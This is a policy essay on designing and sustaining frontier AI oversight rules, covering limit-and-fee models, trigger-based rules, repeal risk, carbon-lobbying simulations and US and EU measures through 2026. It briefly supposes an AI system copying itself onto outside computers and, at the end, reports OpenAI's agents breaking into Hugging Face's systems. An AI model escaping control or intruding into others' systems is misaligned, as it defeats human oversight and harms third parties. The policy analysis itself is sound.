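Let μ be the probability that the technology is beneficial, μ₀ its value at the start, and U(μ, l) and V(μ, l) the expected payoffs of the developer and the regulator before any payment. The limit L is the level that maximises

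U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0) + V(μ₀, l),

and the fee is U(μ₀, L) − U(μ₀, 0), which is everything the developer expects to gain by going to the limit without learning anything.

In an invented example, both sides gain 10l from using a technology at level l if it is beneficial. If it is harmful, the developer loses l², and the regulator, who also counts harm to other people, loses 4l². Both start with a 50 per cent probability of harm, so the developer's expected payoff is U = 5l − 0.5l² and the regulator's is V = 5l − 2l². Without regulation or new evidence, the developer would stop at level 5, while the regulator would prefer 1.25. The sum of the two payoffs is highest at level 2, which becomes the limit, and the fee is 8. The regulator then expects 2 from the technology and receives 8 from the fee, a total of 10.

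No scheme can guarantee the regulator an expected payoff above 10, because the developer might learn nothing and won't pay more than it expects to gain. Under this scheme, learning never lowers that payoff below 10. Further development is free up to the limit, so the developer stops early only when it thinks continuing would harm it. The regulator is more cautious at every level of confidence, so it would want to stop then too. If the developer discovered the truth immediately after paying, it would stop at 0 or go on to 2, and the regulator would get 18 on average.

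A tax on each further step would disturb this agreement. A developer with fairly good news might stop to avoid the tax, even though the regulator would prefer it to continue.

Leaving out the limit is much more dangerous. Suppose there is no rule, and the developer gets a signal that either proves the technology harmful or raises its confidence in the technology's safety to 80 per cent. Confidence rises in 62.5 per cent of cases, and the developer then goes on to level 20. The regulator's average payoff is −100, compared with −25 if the developer had learned nothing. If the good signal raises confidence to 90 per cent, the average is −225. The extra information leaves the public worse off because the good signal is enough to make the developer go on, but not enough for the regulator to want it to. A tax of 2 per unit of development cuts the loss at 90 per cent confidence from 225 to about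 58, but the loss still grows without bound as confidence approaches certainty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They show that, for a broad class of schemes without a hard limit, the worst way of learning starts with a period of no news, after which bad news could arrive at any level. Each step without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to take another. This plausibly describes technologies whose harms are rare and very large. A tax that rises steeply enough would also stop the developer, but only by acting as a limit.

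When the regulator also learns, the best scheme lets the limit change. The regulator raises it if its own evidence becomes more reassuring, or if it expects to learn enough from further development to justify the risk, and lowers it if it becomes more worried. The developer's private confidence does not change the limit, because the regulator cannot tell strong optimism from weak. This is a reason to give the regulator its own testers and to base an oversight rule's triggers on results they can check.

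The result holds for every way of learning, but it depends on the starting probability, which Koh and Sanguanmoo assume both sides share. In the example, the limit is 2 if that probability is 50 per cent, 8 if it is 80 per cent and 18 if it is 90 per cent. They cite forecasts of extreme AI risk in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. The theorem is therefore a good reason for legislators to have a limit, but it does not resolve the dispute over where to set it.

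Several other assumptions are important for AI:

- The developer must always want to go at least as far as the regulator does. If it would sometimes stop too soon, early stopping could hurt the regulator.
- The regulator values revenue. In the example, 8 of the guaranteed 10 come from the fee. If the government cared very little about revenue, the limit would fall towards 1.25.
- There is only one developer, so no rival or foreign company can continue when it stops.
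- The regulator can measure the level and enforce the limit.

Measurement has already caused trouble. Winter and Bullock describe SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after a final training run for its base model that apparently cost less than $6 million. A hard limit based on training cost would not have covered that model.

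Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their scheme to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision and lighter rules. The comparison fits the scheme's free experimentation and boundary better than its fee, which takes the developer's whole expected gain.

### Building capacity before strict rules

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would delay strict rules but spend heavily on the ability to introduce them, an approach they call radical optionality. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that its capabilities and risks are profoundly uncertain. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. If so, they argue, the government should prepare for many outcomes without betting on one.

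Winter and Bullock favour reporting and transparency duties, followed by audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and salaries that attract experts. They also favour rules that take effect only when a trigger is met, and they would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model. They expect these measures to cost companies very little. Under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, for example, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months.

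The public cost could be large, but Winter and Bullock argue that even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, given what is at stake. On its own, this reasoning could also justify a ban that had a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. They avoid that conclusion by weighing lost innovation heavily, arguing that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Someone who thinks AI is an exception could accept their case for capacity and still want licensing now.

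Their strategy does well if AI progress levels off, because the government has only wasted some money and hasn't held back useful products. It does worst if progress is fast and the legislature can't agree on a strict rule in time. Winter and Bullock argue against a broad federal ban on state AI laws because it would be hard to reverse, noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The difficulty of passing laws also weakens the case for leaving a licensing law until later, but it matters less if the legislature passes the conditional law at the start, while the trigger still seems remote.

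Critics also worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise it, and that most of their proposals only collect information or build expertise. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. That lowers the risk of abuse, but officials who learn of an imminent danger might have no legal means to stop it.

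### Filing responses in advance

Even a competent regulator can't handle some emergencies alone. If an AI system copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and several agencies would have to act together. Mengesha accepts that leading developers' safety policies contain clear internal triggers, but outsiders often don't know how a company will decide what to do after a warning. His proposed remedy, the Scenario Response Registry, would combine a public library of scenarios with response plans filed by organisations.

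Each plan would include an action, the threshold that triggers it and the resources set aside for it. Because all plans would be dated and use the same format, the authority running the registry could find gaps and conflicts, such as two companies that each expect the other to shut down a service. The full plans could remain confidential.

Mengesha bases the case for sharing plans partly on experiments about climate change, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. He attributes the collapse to doubt about what the others would do. A registry would reduce that doubt, but it wouldn't reveal where the dangerous threshold lies.

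Organisations could still file plans they don't intend to follow. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and requiring a bond that the organisation loses if it fails to act when its own trigger is met. The bond would have to be large. If a three-month pause would cost a developer $1.5 billion, and the developer sees a 50 per cent chance that the authority would enforce the penalty, pausing is cheaper only if the bond exceeds $3 billion.

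He also acknowledges that the scenarios may be badly chosen, that filed plans may create false confidence, and that companies or officials may shape the list to suit themselves. Nobody has tried the registry yet. Its smallest version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so a few companies and one government could test it without waiting for an international agreement.

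### Triggers that their authors can rewrite

A trigger restrains a developer only if the developer can't remove it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was one of the best-known sets of voluntary triggers. It tied stricter safeguards to rising capabilities and included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

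Anthropic's change has a reasonable defence. If a careful developer stops and a less careful one overtakes it, the pause may leave the public no safer. Adaptive planners also expect people to revise triggers, and Haasnoot and colleagues say that signposts and their critical values can change as new information arrives. But Anthropic itself decided whether to change a trigger meant to restrain it. When a company does this, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or simply found its promise too burdensome.

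The new condition also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest and developers have the strongest motive to cut corners. Mengesha had already identified a weaker form of this problem in an Anthropic proposal that would let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He considers such conditional commitments the right kind of mechanism, but notes that this one relaxes protection without improving the response to harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not cover this problem because it includes only one developer.

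A statute could give the power to revise the rules to a regulator rather than the developer. The regulator could replace an outdated test or tighten a trigger quickly, but any relaxation would need published evidence, an independent review and a year's notice. The legislature could still repeal the whole arrangement. The notice period would also be harmful if the trigger turned out to be wrong. If foreign rivals' measured capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold during that year, and the developers held back would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

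## Political durability as part of a rule's performance

Political durability is how likely a rule is to stay in force and be enforced as governments and interests change. Developers who can't rewrite an oversight rule themselves can still lobby a legislature to repeal it, so an analyst who scores the rule as if it will stay in force leaves out one of the main ways it can fail.

Political durability includes enforcement because a government can keep a rule in law but stop paying for inspectors. Suppose a rule brings a benefit of 10 in its first year, and the benefit then halves every year as enforcement declines. Even if nobody repeals the rule, its benefits add up to 20, the same as two years of full enforcement.

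A rule's strictness, legal form and popularity are each imperfect guides to how long it will last. Strict rules often provoke more opposition, but a strict rule that earns money for some large companies can outlast a mild one that nobody defends. Repealing a statute takes a new vote, whereas a company can drop a voluntary commitment on its own. Still, a voluntary standard can last for decades if insurers and customers insist on it, and a statute can lose its budget in a year. A popular rule can also be vulnerable, because most voters may approve of testing AI models without ever checking what happens to the testing agency, while the companies that pay for the tests will check.

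### What repeal does to a rule's value

Suppose a rule brings a benefit b in every year it is in force, and each year there is a constant chance h that the legislature repeals it before the next. The rule is certain to be in force in the first year, has a probability of 1 − h of being in force in the second, and (1 − h)² in the third. The total is

expected benefit = b × [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …] = b / h.

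In a hypothetical comparison, a strict rule has a yearly benefit of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of repeal each year, while a mild rule has a yearly benefit of 4 and a 10 per cent chance. The strict rule lasts two and a half years on average, for a total benefit of 25, and the mild rule lasts ten years on average, for a total of 40. The strict rule produces the larger total only if its yearly chance of repeal falls below 25 per cent.

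Nobody knows h for a real oversight rule, because it depends on future elections and on what companies will want by then. But an analyst can compare the two rules using only the ratio of their chances of repeal. The strict rule's yearly benefit is 2.5 times the mild rule's, so it does better whenever its chance of repeal is less than 2.5 times as high. If the analyst draws the strict rule's chance uniformly from 5 to 60 per cent and the mild rule's from 5 to 30 per cent, the strict rule does better in about two thirds of futures. That figure depends on the ranges and on drawing the two chances independently, although a government hostile to regulation would probably raise both.

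The result also depends on how many years the legislature counts.

| Years counted | Strict rule | Mild rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 35.1 |
| No limit | 25.0 | 40.0 |

The mild rule overtakes the strict rule only in the tenth year. Someone who expects the worst danger from AI within five years should therefore prefer the strict rule, even though it will probably no longer be in force by then. The mild rule's advantage comes so late that a reporting duty written today may no longer suit the AI models it covers.

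The formula also assumes that no rule follows a repeal. If the legislature replaced the strict rule with the mild one, the two together would yield 25 + 40 = 65, and starting with the strict rule would be clearly better. If the fight over the strict rule instead discredited AI oversight for a generation, the total would stay at 25. An analyst therefore has to model both the likelihood of a repeal and what follows it.

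### How a rule changes its own support

A constant h is a simplification, because a rule affects its own chance of repeal. An audit requirement creates audit firms whose income depends on it. Developers hire compliance staff, and insurers may start to rely on the audit reports. But the requirement also gives the developers that pay for audits a reason to organize together against it. Developers that can comply more cheaply can gain customers from the rest, which changes how much money each side has for lobbying.

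A rule's costs usually arrive before its beneficiaries have organised, so its survival depends partly on how quickly support develops. A rule with a constant 30 per cent yearly chance of repeal has a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten years. If the yearly chance of repeal starts at 30 per cent but falls by a quarter each year as supporters accumulate, the rule has a 29 per cent chance of surviving that long. Even then, the legislature will more likely than not repeal it within three years, so support that takes five years to develop comes too late for most such rules.

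Political scientists call these effects policy feedback. Eric Patashnik studied reforms that legislatures passed during brief periods of public concern, in areas such as social protection and deregulation, and what happened to them once the concern faded. According to RAND's *An Evolutionary Model of Industry Transformation and the Political Sustainability of Emission Control Policies* (2013), he found that reforms were more likely to last if they created supportive and enduring constituencies. AI legislation might well pass in a similar period, such as the months after a serious incident.

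Companies can be part of such a constituency even when a rule raises their costs. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard explains that some firms lobby for limits on carbon emissions because they expect to adapt cheaply and gain market share. In the model in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (2018), a polluting firm first invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict protection, which takes customers from a rival that hasn't invested. A rule that leads some developers to invest early in safety testing could gain supporters in the same way.

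### A model of carbon prices and the firms that fight over them

The 2013 RAND report, by Steven Isley, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Raffaele Vardavas, describes a simulation built around this feedback. Policymakers have one brief opportunity to set up a carbon tax, and then later governments and the firms that lobby them decide how high it goes. The simulation is meant to find which initial design leads to low emissions decades later.

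Each step of the simulation is one year. Firms sell the same product, and each firm's price is its carbon tax per unit plus its labour cost with a markup. Firms that charge less than the average gain customers:

new share = old share × [1 − χ × (firm's price − average price) / average price],

where χ is the speed at which customers switch. Firms earn nothing extra on the carbon tax they pass on, so a firm's profit from a higher tax depends on whether it sells more or fewer units.

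An invented example shows what each of two firms wants. Both charge 10, but carbon tax makes up 1 of the clean firm's price and 3 of the dirty firm's. The government then doubles the tax. Suppose χ is 1 and total demand falls by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the average price. Both values are within RAND's ranges.

| | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price before and after | 10 → 11 | 10 → 13 |
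| Market share | 50% → 54% | 50% → 46% |
| Units sold | 50 → 51.3 | 50 → 43.4 |

The clean firm gains 1.3 units and the dirty firm loses 6.6, because the clean firm has a larger share of a smaller market. RAND therefore expected opponents of a high tax to have more at stake than supporters, and in a sample run the opponents usually lobbied more successfully. Even a low-emission firm may oppose a higher carbon tax if its main advantage is its efficient use of labour, because the tax makes that advantage count for less.

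Every year, each firm joins either a lobby for a higher tax or a lobby for a lower one, depending on how a small increase would affect its profit. The government starts from its own estimate of the damage that a ton of carbon does, and moves away from it only if the lobbies compensate it. This compensation could be campaign money, or, less cynically, information that changes the government's view of other social needs. The compensation it requires is s × (tax − estimate)², where s measures how firmly the government holds to its estimate. Within a certain range around the estimate, bargaining leads to

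tax = estimate + (gain to the high-tax lobby − loss to the low-tax lobby) / (2s),

with the gain and loss measured per extra dollar of tax. Suppose the estimate is $30, s is 0.2, and an extra dollar brings one lobby a gain of 1 and costs the other 5. The tax is then $20. If clean firms grow until their gain is 3, it rises to $25, although the government's opinion hasn't changed.

The tax affects later years through firms' investments. Each firm spends part of its budget on research, to invent technology or to copy a competitor's. It divides the money for inventions between cutting emissions and saving labour, depending partly on the tax it expects. If the research succeeds, the firm can buy better equipment the following year, which changes its costs, its market share and possibly the lobby it joins. Bankrupt firms leave, and new ones enter with technology copied from successful competitors.

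To find realistic settings, RAND simulated the years from 1950 to 2010 without a carbon tax. The team ran each of 15,000 combinations of economic assumptions 100 times with different random events. It kept the runs that matched history on economic growth, labour productivity, the fall in emissions per unit of output, and the estimated market share of firms that would have opposed a carbon tax. Of 1.5 million runs, 183 passed, and they came from only 20 combinations. The team picked ten varied combinations as starting points for about 20,000 simulated futures.

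In those futures, emissions per unit of output fell fastest, and the high-tax lobby was strongest, when research offered better prospects for cutting carbon than for saving labour. Very frequent innovation and imitation weakened that lobby, because the firms' technologies became too similar for a tax to favour any of them. The details of how the government responded to lobbying mattered little, apart from how firmly it held to its own estimate.

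The team also tested grandfathering, which exempted equipment that firms already owned from some or all of the tax. It had expected the exemption to weaken opposition from established firms and help cut emissions. More established firms joined the high-tax lobby, but the exemption had little or no effect on how fast emissions fell. New firms had to pay the full tax while competing with exempt rivals, so they lobbied hard against the tax. Established firms did the same once they bought new equipment. Contributions from the low-tax lobby rose tenfold and dropped back when the exemption ended.

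A later version of the model produced a more useful design, in which the government returns the tax revenue to firms in proportion to their market share. Isley, Lempert and colleagues (2015) report in *The effect of near-term policy choices on long-term greenhouse gas transformation pathways* that emissions per unit of output fall faster under this design, because it creates a constituency for keeping the policy. In the two-firm example, the clean firm pays 2 per unit after the tax doubles and the dirty firm pays 6. If both get back the average of 4, the clean firm gains 2 on every unit it sells, and the average cost of production doesn't rise. A catalogue entry for the model lists mathematical documentation but no public code, so outsiders would have to rebuild the model to check the result.

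Evidence from the Waxman-Markey bill supports part of this account. The bill would have created a national US market in emission permits. It passed the House in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Rode and a co-author used stock prices to estimate which firms investors expected to gain or lose. They calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* puts the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion, which implies that the whole law was worth about $460 billion.

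The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, yet the losers had more influence. Counting supporters or adding up their budgets is therefore not enough, and RAND's explanation that opponents have more to lose is at best incomplete. emLab notes that subtle changes in how the government allocates revenue could make such policies more politically robust. This is consistent with the 2015 simulation, though that simulation covers what happens after a law passes, while the study of the bill is about passing one.

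### What carries over from carbon to AI

The market-share mechanism plausibly applies to AI. Developers that already run dangerous-capability tests would pay less to comply with a testing rule than rivals starting from nothing. They might therefore support the rule for as long as it gave them an advantage. If every developer learned to test equally well, that advantage would disappear and, on RAND's account, companies' support for the rule would weaken.

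The result on grandfathering is a warning for legislators who want to win over large developers by exempting models already on the market. The exemption would turn new companies into opponents, because they would have to pay for tests that their rivals' existing models had avoided. Established companies might join them when they released their next model. AI developers replace their models much faster than manufacturers replace machinery, so any goodwill from the exemption could be gone within a year or two.

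Returning revenue is harder to copy in AI oversight because a reporting duty, unlike a carbon tax, raises no money. A legislature could charge a fee on computing power used for training and give the proceeds to developers that pass an audit, in proportion to their sales. That might build support for audits among developers, but most of the money would go to the largest companies, and nobody has modelled whether it would make an AI rule last longer.

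Other parts of the model fit AI badly:

- RAND assumed that later governments could change the tax but never abolish the policy. For AI rules, outright repeal is one of the main possibilities.
- A carbon tax is a single number, which lobbies can push up or down. An AI statute has many provisions, and a company may support one and fight another.
- Regulators can measure emissions fairly well. They can't measure how much an AI rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so its supporters have less to point to when somebody proposes repeal.
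- The historical simulations started with 200 equally large firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one merger or change of leadership could turn a majority for a rule into a majority against it.
- RAND could check its economic assumptions against 50 years of historical trends. Frontier AI rules have existed for only a few years.

The model also leaves out foreign competitors, national security and voters' fears, all of which could outweigh the interests of domestic developers. It is still a useful template for the list of relationships in an AI study. An analyst could start with a few developers that differ in compliance costs, let each one's support for the rule change yearly with its profits, and add a chance of repeal that depends on the balance between supporters and opponents. Running such a model with many assumptions about how companies respond would show which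 designs keep their supporters, though the numbers would be worth little as a forecast.

### The thin record of AI measures

Very few past AI measures can be used to estimate the chance of repeal. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger collections, with 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents on AI from many countries. It tests how well AI models predict whether a measure will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. People annotated 679 cases in detail.

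For the United States, they searched 82,967 federal bills from six Congresses and found 558 related to AI, of which 14 (2.5 per cent) became law. That share may still rise, because the latest of these Congresses doesn't end until January 2027. The difficulty of passing a bill also protects existing federal laws, since a repeal has to get through Congress too, but it doesn't protect the enforcing agency's budget.

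Whether a measure passed could be predicted mostly from its jurisdiction. Le and colleagues score these predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of adopted and failed measures predicted correctly, on which guessing scores 0.5. A method using only the jurisdiction scored 0.86. An AI model given a description of the measure scored 0.80, and 0.89 when also given the events leading up to it. The collection therefore contains only weak evidence that a measure's content determines whether it passes.

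An old bill's outcome may be in an AI model's training data, so a fair test needs measures decided after that data ends. Le and colleagues found only three such measures that failed, a state bill that a governor vetoed and two international measures that their sponsors withdrew. This shortage of failures is the main gap in the evidence, so the researchers have set aside 68 dated predictions to check after the current Congress ends.

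Even a complete record of adoption would not measure durability, because a law can be repealed in any year after it passes. If all 14 federal laws had been in force for three years without a repeal, those 42 years of combined experience would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly chance of repeal of up to about 7 per cent. At that rate, about half of such laws would be repealed within ten years. The laws Congress passed were also probably milder than the licensing rule, whose chance of repeal a legislature would most like to know.

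Some analysts might try to fill the gap by having AI models play the companies and governments. In one simulation by Le and colleagues, ten AI agents argued about the 2022 American export controls on advanced chips. They exchanged 270 arguments over ten rounds, and no agent changed position. In a related simulation, 13 agents that could make deals formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese participant. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Coalitions that depend so much on the instructions are weak evidence about real ones. The lack of position changes in the first simulation is also a problem for studying durability, because an analyst mainly needs to know when companies change sides.

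Le and colleagues also compared how well these methods identify who gains and who loses from a measure. A single AI model given all the affected parties' positions together scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, while separate agents, each given only its own position, scored 0.65. Agents may still be useful for suggesting deals an analyst hasn't thought of, which the analyst can then add to the set of futures.

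### When a lasting rule does harm

The formula b / h multiplies a rule's yearly effect by its expected life, so a harmful rule does more total damage the longer it is expected to last. A rule with a yearly effect of −6 does total damage of 15 if its yearly chance of repeal is 40 per cent, and 60 if it is 10 per cent. Legislators who design a frontier AI rule today have a good chance of getting it wrong because they know so little about the models it will cover.

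Those choosing an oversight rule should want one that is hard to repeal if it works but easy otherwise. Suppose the mild rule has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 4 a year and a 30 per cent chance of losing 6.

| Yearly chance of repeal if the rule works | Yearly chance if it does harm | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 50% | 24.4 |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from ending the rule sooner if it turns out to be harmful. Policy feedback makes this harder by creating a constituency that lowers the chance of repeal whether or not the rule works. Audit firms, for example, earn as much from useless audits as from useful ones, and if the audits are useless, these firms may be the only reason the rule survives. A legislature that creates such a constituency should also commission regular reviews from people who don't profit from the rule.

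A legislature could also make only part of the arrangement durable. It could protect the regulator's budget and right to information, and let the tests, thresholds and penalties change as evidence arrives. RAND's carbon policy had this form, with a permanent framework and an adjustable tax. But the lobbies then fight over the adjustments, and in the simulation they often kept the tax well below the level the government considered right.

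Durability can also be a sign that incumbents have captured a rule. RAND found futures in which a strong lobby formed for a high carbon tax even though research offered little prospect of cutting emissions. Most of the market wanted the tax because it slowed rivals with better labour-saving technology. An AI licensing system could attract similar support from large developers that can afford the compliance costs and want fewer competitors. Their support might keep the system in place for decades, and an analyst who looked only at its survival would count it as a success.

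Scoring a rule on durability also gives companies a reason to exaggerate their opposition. If the analyst estimates the chance of repeal from what companies say they will oppose, a developer can lower a strict rule's score by threatening to fight it. Legislators who drop the rule because of that score have yielded to an untested threat. Companies' past lobbying spending and their behavior after similar rules passed are harder to fake, though the Waxman-Markey bill shows that spending is also a poor guide to influence.

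A later government may be more dangerous than the companies. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) studies governments that use AI to make administrative decisions and set up standard checks to keep those decisions lawful. In its model, lawmakers put safeguards in place, and officials then adopt AI under pressure to save money. A successor inherits the system and, with some probability, wants to abuse it. Clear rules and records make blatant abuse easier to detect, but the successor can also use them to learn which actions pass review, and officials can keep revising a decision until it passes.

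Peterson gives the example of a government that wants to turn a regulatory agency against its opponents while appearing to follow the law. In a traditional agency, it would have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively. If each of ten officials had an independent 20 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objected would be only 11 per cent. An AI review system that applies one fixed standard removes most of these chances to object. Peterson concludes that once blatant violations are no longer worthwhile, reforms that increase both auditing and standardisation can raise the overall risk. Later governments may also find the system hard to undo, even if the pressure that led to it was temporary.

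His model doesn't cover rules for AI developers, so it applies to them only by analogy. A licensing office could resemble his agency if it used a fixed set of tests. A government could approve a dangerous model from a developer it favoured if the model happened to pass the tests, or delay a critic's licence with endless lawful requests for documents. The more durable the office, the more likely it is that a government willing to abuse it in these ways will eventually run it.

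Peterson recommends judging safeguards by what they would let a future insider do, as well as by how well they expose violations now. He doesn't recommend giving up on standard procedures, since they also protect people from arbitrary decisions. For AI licensing, his approach could mean letting courts review refusals quickly, recording every repeated attempt to get a decision through, and having an independent body keep some of the tests secret. Secret tests would be harder for officials to exploit, but they would also make it harder for developers to know what the law requires.

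These objections are good reasons not to treat a rule's survival as a goal in itself. An analyst can account for durability by adding up the rule's benefits and harms over the years it is likely to stay in force, under good governments and bad ones. Giving the rule extra points for lasting would count the good years twice and reward a harmful rule for being hard to remove.

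## What has happened to AI oversight rules and their supporters since 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of frontier AI to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). A president can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without Congress.

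Most later measures have survived, but several lost their strictest provisions before they passed, and some do not apply yet.

| Measure | Legal form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Presidential order | Repealed in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | State bill | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | State law | Kept, but lost an audit duty before the final text |
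| RAISE Act, New York (December 2025) | State law | Kept, but lost an audit duty before signature; applies from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | State law | Kept, with compulsory outside evaluation |
| AI Act, European Union (June 2024) | EU law | Kept, with some duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary promise | Two months old |

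### Orders, agency rules and promises

The government can rescind agency rules as quickly as presidential orders. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of advanced AI chips, but the government rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026).

Voluntary arrangements have lasted better. NIST, the federal standards institute, published its guide to managing AI risks before the Biden order, and the guide is still in effect. The government's AI Safety Institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By June 2026 it had agreements to test unreleased models from five developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. However, the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's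 work (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

The Trump administration also nearly reversed its own position. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. A senior White House adviser then said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove such models safe before releasing them. The order Trump signed in June merely lets companies offer the government early access.

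On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep to it.

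### State laws that passed in a milder form

California's SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, followed it with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. Both laws mainly require developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

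The first version of the RAISE Act also required developers to hire outside evaluators, but New York legislators removed this duty after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois then required outside evaluation in SB 315, which lawmakers had approved by June 2026.

The shutdown requirement has also returned. CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, but by November 2026 members of Congress were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill among those awaiting the new Congress.

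CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. These state laws, like the AI laws Congress has passed, are probably milder than a licensing law, so their survival would be weak evidence of how long licensing would last.

Federal opposition has also stopped a mild state bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the Senate did not pass it. Republican Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. He plans to reintroduce it.

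### Whether legal form decides how long a rule lasts

A statute is harder to cancel than an order, but legislatures have weakened or delayed statutes too. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered automated decisions about people, such as hiring decisions, rather than frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

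The European Union has kept its AI Act but delayed part of it. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, *Between Niti and Nyaya*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July and moved other high-risk duties to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delays apply to high-risk uses, not to the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

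Gaikwad and colleagues compare how long AI protections of different legal forms lasted. In December 2020, the US government required its agencies to list their uses of AI, and that requirement has survived two changes of president. A 2024 memorandum also required agencies to tell people when they used AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and an appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but removed the notice and the opt-out. In Canada, similar protections depend on a directive that the executive can amend, and an AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

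From such cases, Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that legal form decides how long a protection lasts. In their account, executive duties to track the government's own AI came quickly and persisted. Administrative rights for the people affected came quickly but were easy to revoke, and statutory rights came slowly but were durable.

The comparison is too thin to support this conclusion. It is a short passage in a study of North Carolina, doesn't measure how long rules lasted, and mostly concerns governments' own use of AI instead of duties on developers. Executive action created both the duty to list AI systems and the duty to notify people, yet only the first survived. The content of the two duties may explain this better than their legal form, since a list gives officials useful information and a notice gives the public a reason to complain. The Colorado and European cases also show that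 "durable" is too strong a word for statutes.

Rules that stay in force may also not be implemented. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

### Companies and donors that changed sides

In 2023, OpenAI supported licensing for frontier models. Three years later its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light federal regulation and no separate state rules. He had given $25 million of his own money and planned to give as much again, but withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September OpenAI called for compulsory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

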